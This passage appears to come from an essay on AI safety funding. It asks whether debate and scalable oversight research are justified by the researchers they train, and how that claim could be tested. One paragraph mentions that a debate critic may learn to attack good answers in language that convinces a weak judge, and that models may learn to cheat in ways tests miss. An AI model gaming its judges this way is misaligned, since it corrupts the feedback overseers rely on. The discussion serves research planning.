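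Debate has helped judges in some settings and done nothing in others, and researchers now have a reasonable idea why. They have not shown that training a frontier model with debate makes it more honest, which was the original hope. Oversight research has therefore produced some real findings, but its supporters still lack the result that would make the talent argument unnecessary.

### Would companies have found debate anyway?

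Safety researchers disagree about whether companies need their help to develop debate, even assuming it works. Sceptics think that anything which improves the feedback used in training also makes models more useful, so the many people working on better products would notice it and adopt it anyway. On this view, funding debate is a poor use of safety money whether or not the method works.

Defenders reply that debate is hard to get right because it requires training two models against each other, which is expensive, and many small choices about the rules can ruin the result. For example, a critic rewarded only for getting answers rejected may learn to attack good answers in language that convinces a weak judge. A company that first tried debate when it urgently needed better oversight would probably do it badly and give up.

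The two sides are closer than this suggests, because sceptics can still favour some work on debate. A model might learn to cheat in ways that ordinary tests of feedback quality miss. Product teams would have little reason to look for such cheating, so a form of debate that caught it might never be developed without safety researchers.

This dispute affects the talent argument. If defenders are right about the many small choices, a published paper is a poor way of passing the method on, and a company would want people who had already made the mistakes. Oversight projects would then have trained the people needed to use their results. That would be a much better version of the talent argument than one in which people leave for unrelated work. If a company does adopt debate, researchers could also check this version by finding out whether anyone from the earlier projects helped to build it.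 But if the sceptics are right, product teams will work out the details themselves, and this reason for valuing the trainees disappears.

### The same argument for interpretability

If the talent argument can excuse every project, it gives a funder no reason to choose one over another. Interpretability is a good test, because critics have also said its results are not much use. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued against almost every reason people had given for expecting interpretability to make AI safer.

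If he was right, supporters of interpretability could still answer that it attracts able people who enjoy taking models apart, and that some of them later move to more useful safety work. This is the talent argument applied to interpretability instead of debate. Someone who accepts it for debate but rejects it for interpretability should have a reason other than that debate produces researchers, since interpretability does too.

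The funders' plans have the same problem. OpenAI offered its student fellowships for interpretability as well as scalable oversight, and Anthropic's fellows could choose to work on dangerous capabilities or resistance to attacks instead. If the newcomers would have been equally welcome in any of these subjects, their recruitment is a return on the fellowships rather than on scalable oversight research.

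Supporters can avoid this objection by making the narrower claim, suggested by Irving and Askell's proposal, that experiments on human judges might bring in social scientists who have no role in other safety research. Irving argued in his 2025 talk that the field had put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly into a handful of approaches, so a few ideas from other disciplines could make a large difference. If so, a good psychologist might contribute more to the field than another machine-learning graduate.

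A funder doesn't need to train such people, though. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced a grant to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, economists who study how rules and incentives affect behaviour. Their existing work is close to designing rules under which a liar should lose. Paying them to apply it to AI is probably quicker than teaching it to a student through a debate project. OpenAI similarly planned in 2019 to hire people who already knew how to run experiments.

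The narrower claim has the advantage of being testable. Supporters would have to give it up if hardly any social scientists joined oversight projects, or if those who joined soon left. The general claim that research trains researchers can't be tested this way, because it is true of nearly all research.

### What would count against it?

The talent argument is easy to defend no matter what former assistants go on to do. If one joins a frontier safety team, a defender can say that the project helped staff it. If she joins an evaluator, the defender can say that her skills proved more widely useful than expected. If she starts a company, she can be described as putting the ideas into practice, and if she leaves the field, as a well-informed supporter of AI safety elsewhere. Someone who counts all of these outcomes as successes is no longer making a claim about what the project achieved.

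Ngo's warning about convenient imagined pasts, in *What just happened?*, applies here. A defender of Ought can imagine that without it Stuhlmüller's colleagues would never have thought about AI safety, while a critic can imagine that they would all have joined OpenAI a year sooner. Both can do this without checking any facts, and each will probably find their own version more natural.

Supporters can also keep changing their account of what the field lacked. When Open Philanthropy first funded Ought, it wanted research on a neglected subject. A supporter who is disappointed with the research can now say that the real shortage was of people or, if there turn out to be plenty of people, of mentors. Each of these shortages may have been real, but a supporter who names the shortage only after seeing what the project produced will always find that it produced the right thing.

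Debate researchers held their own method to a stricter standard. Barnes and her colleagues reported that they had missed their target for correct verdicts, and Parrish and colleagues put their negative results in the titles of two papers. No one has set a comparable target for the training. Supporters could set one before they look at the results, for instance that people who got a place will be at least ten percentage points more likely to hold a safety job two years later than similar people who did not. If the difference is only two points, they should drop or at least weaken the argument.

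So the argument can fail in principle, but hardly anyone has tested it, since the main training programmes haven't published comparison groups. This is only partly its supporters' fault, because most oversight projects are too small to study on their own. Supporters can honestly say "we can't tell yet", but the claim that the people were obviously worth it is harder to defend.

### An unplanned benefit is still a benefit

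The best reply to the charge is that people's motives don't settle whether their argument is true. If the physics debates led Barnes to start METR sooner, the field got METR sooner, whatever OpenAI intended in 2019. CERN built the Large Hadron Collider to study particles, but Florio and colleagues were still right to count the training students received there as a benefit. If the talent argument came late and suits the people who make it, that is only a reason to check it carefully.

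Motives matter for how much to trust the evidence. Someone looking for a justification will remember Barnes and Rein, forget the assistants who went into advertising, and tend to believe a trainee who says the project changed her life. We should give less weight to examples that supporters picked themselves, and more to complete lists of participants and to records from before anyone knew how things would turn out, such as Bowman's 2023 explanation of why his group built GPQA.

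The reply also works much better for past grants than for new ones. A funder can count lucky benefits when she evaluates a past grant, but she needs some reason to expect similar luck before she counts them in favor of a new one. Open Philanthropy could not have planned on METR when choosing what to fund in 2018, and another debate project is unlikely to produce a second METR.

If training is part of the reason for a new grant, the applicants should say how many people they will train and in what. Funders already have most of what they need to enforce that commitment. The Alignment Project normally pays its grantees monthly, after they report on agreed milestones, and checks at the end whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. It could make training one of those outcomes for projects that claim it as a benefit. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and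 a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, but the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The cost of the training is harder to separate out, but a funder can estimate it roughly by asking what she would pay for the research alone. If a student fellowship costs $150,000, as OpenAI's does, and the research is worth $100,000 to her, she is paying $50,000 for the training, which also takes up a supervisor's time. She should then find out whether a project on another subject would train the student equally well for less. If the research is worth the full $150,000 to her, she can fund it without the talent argument and treat any training as a bonus.
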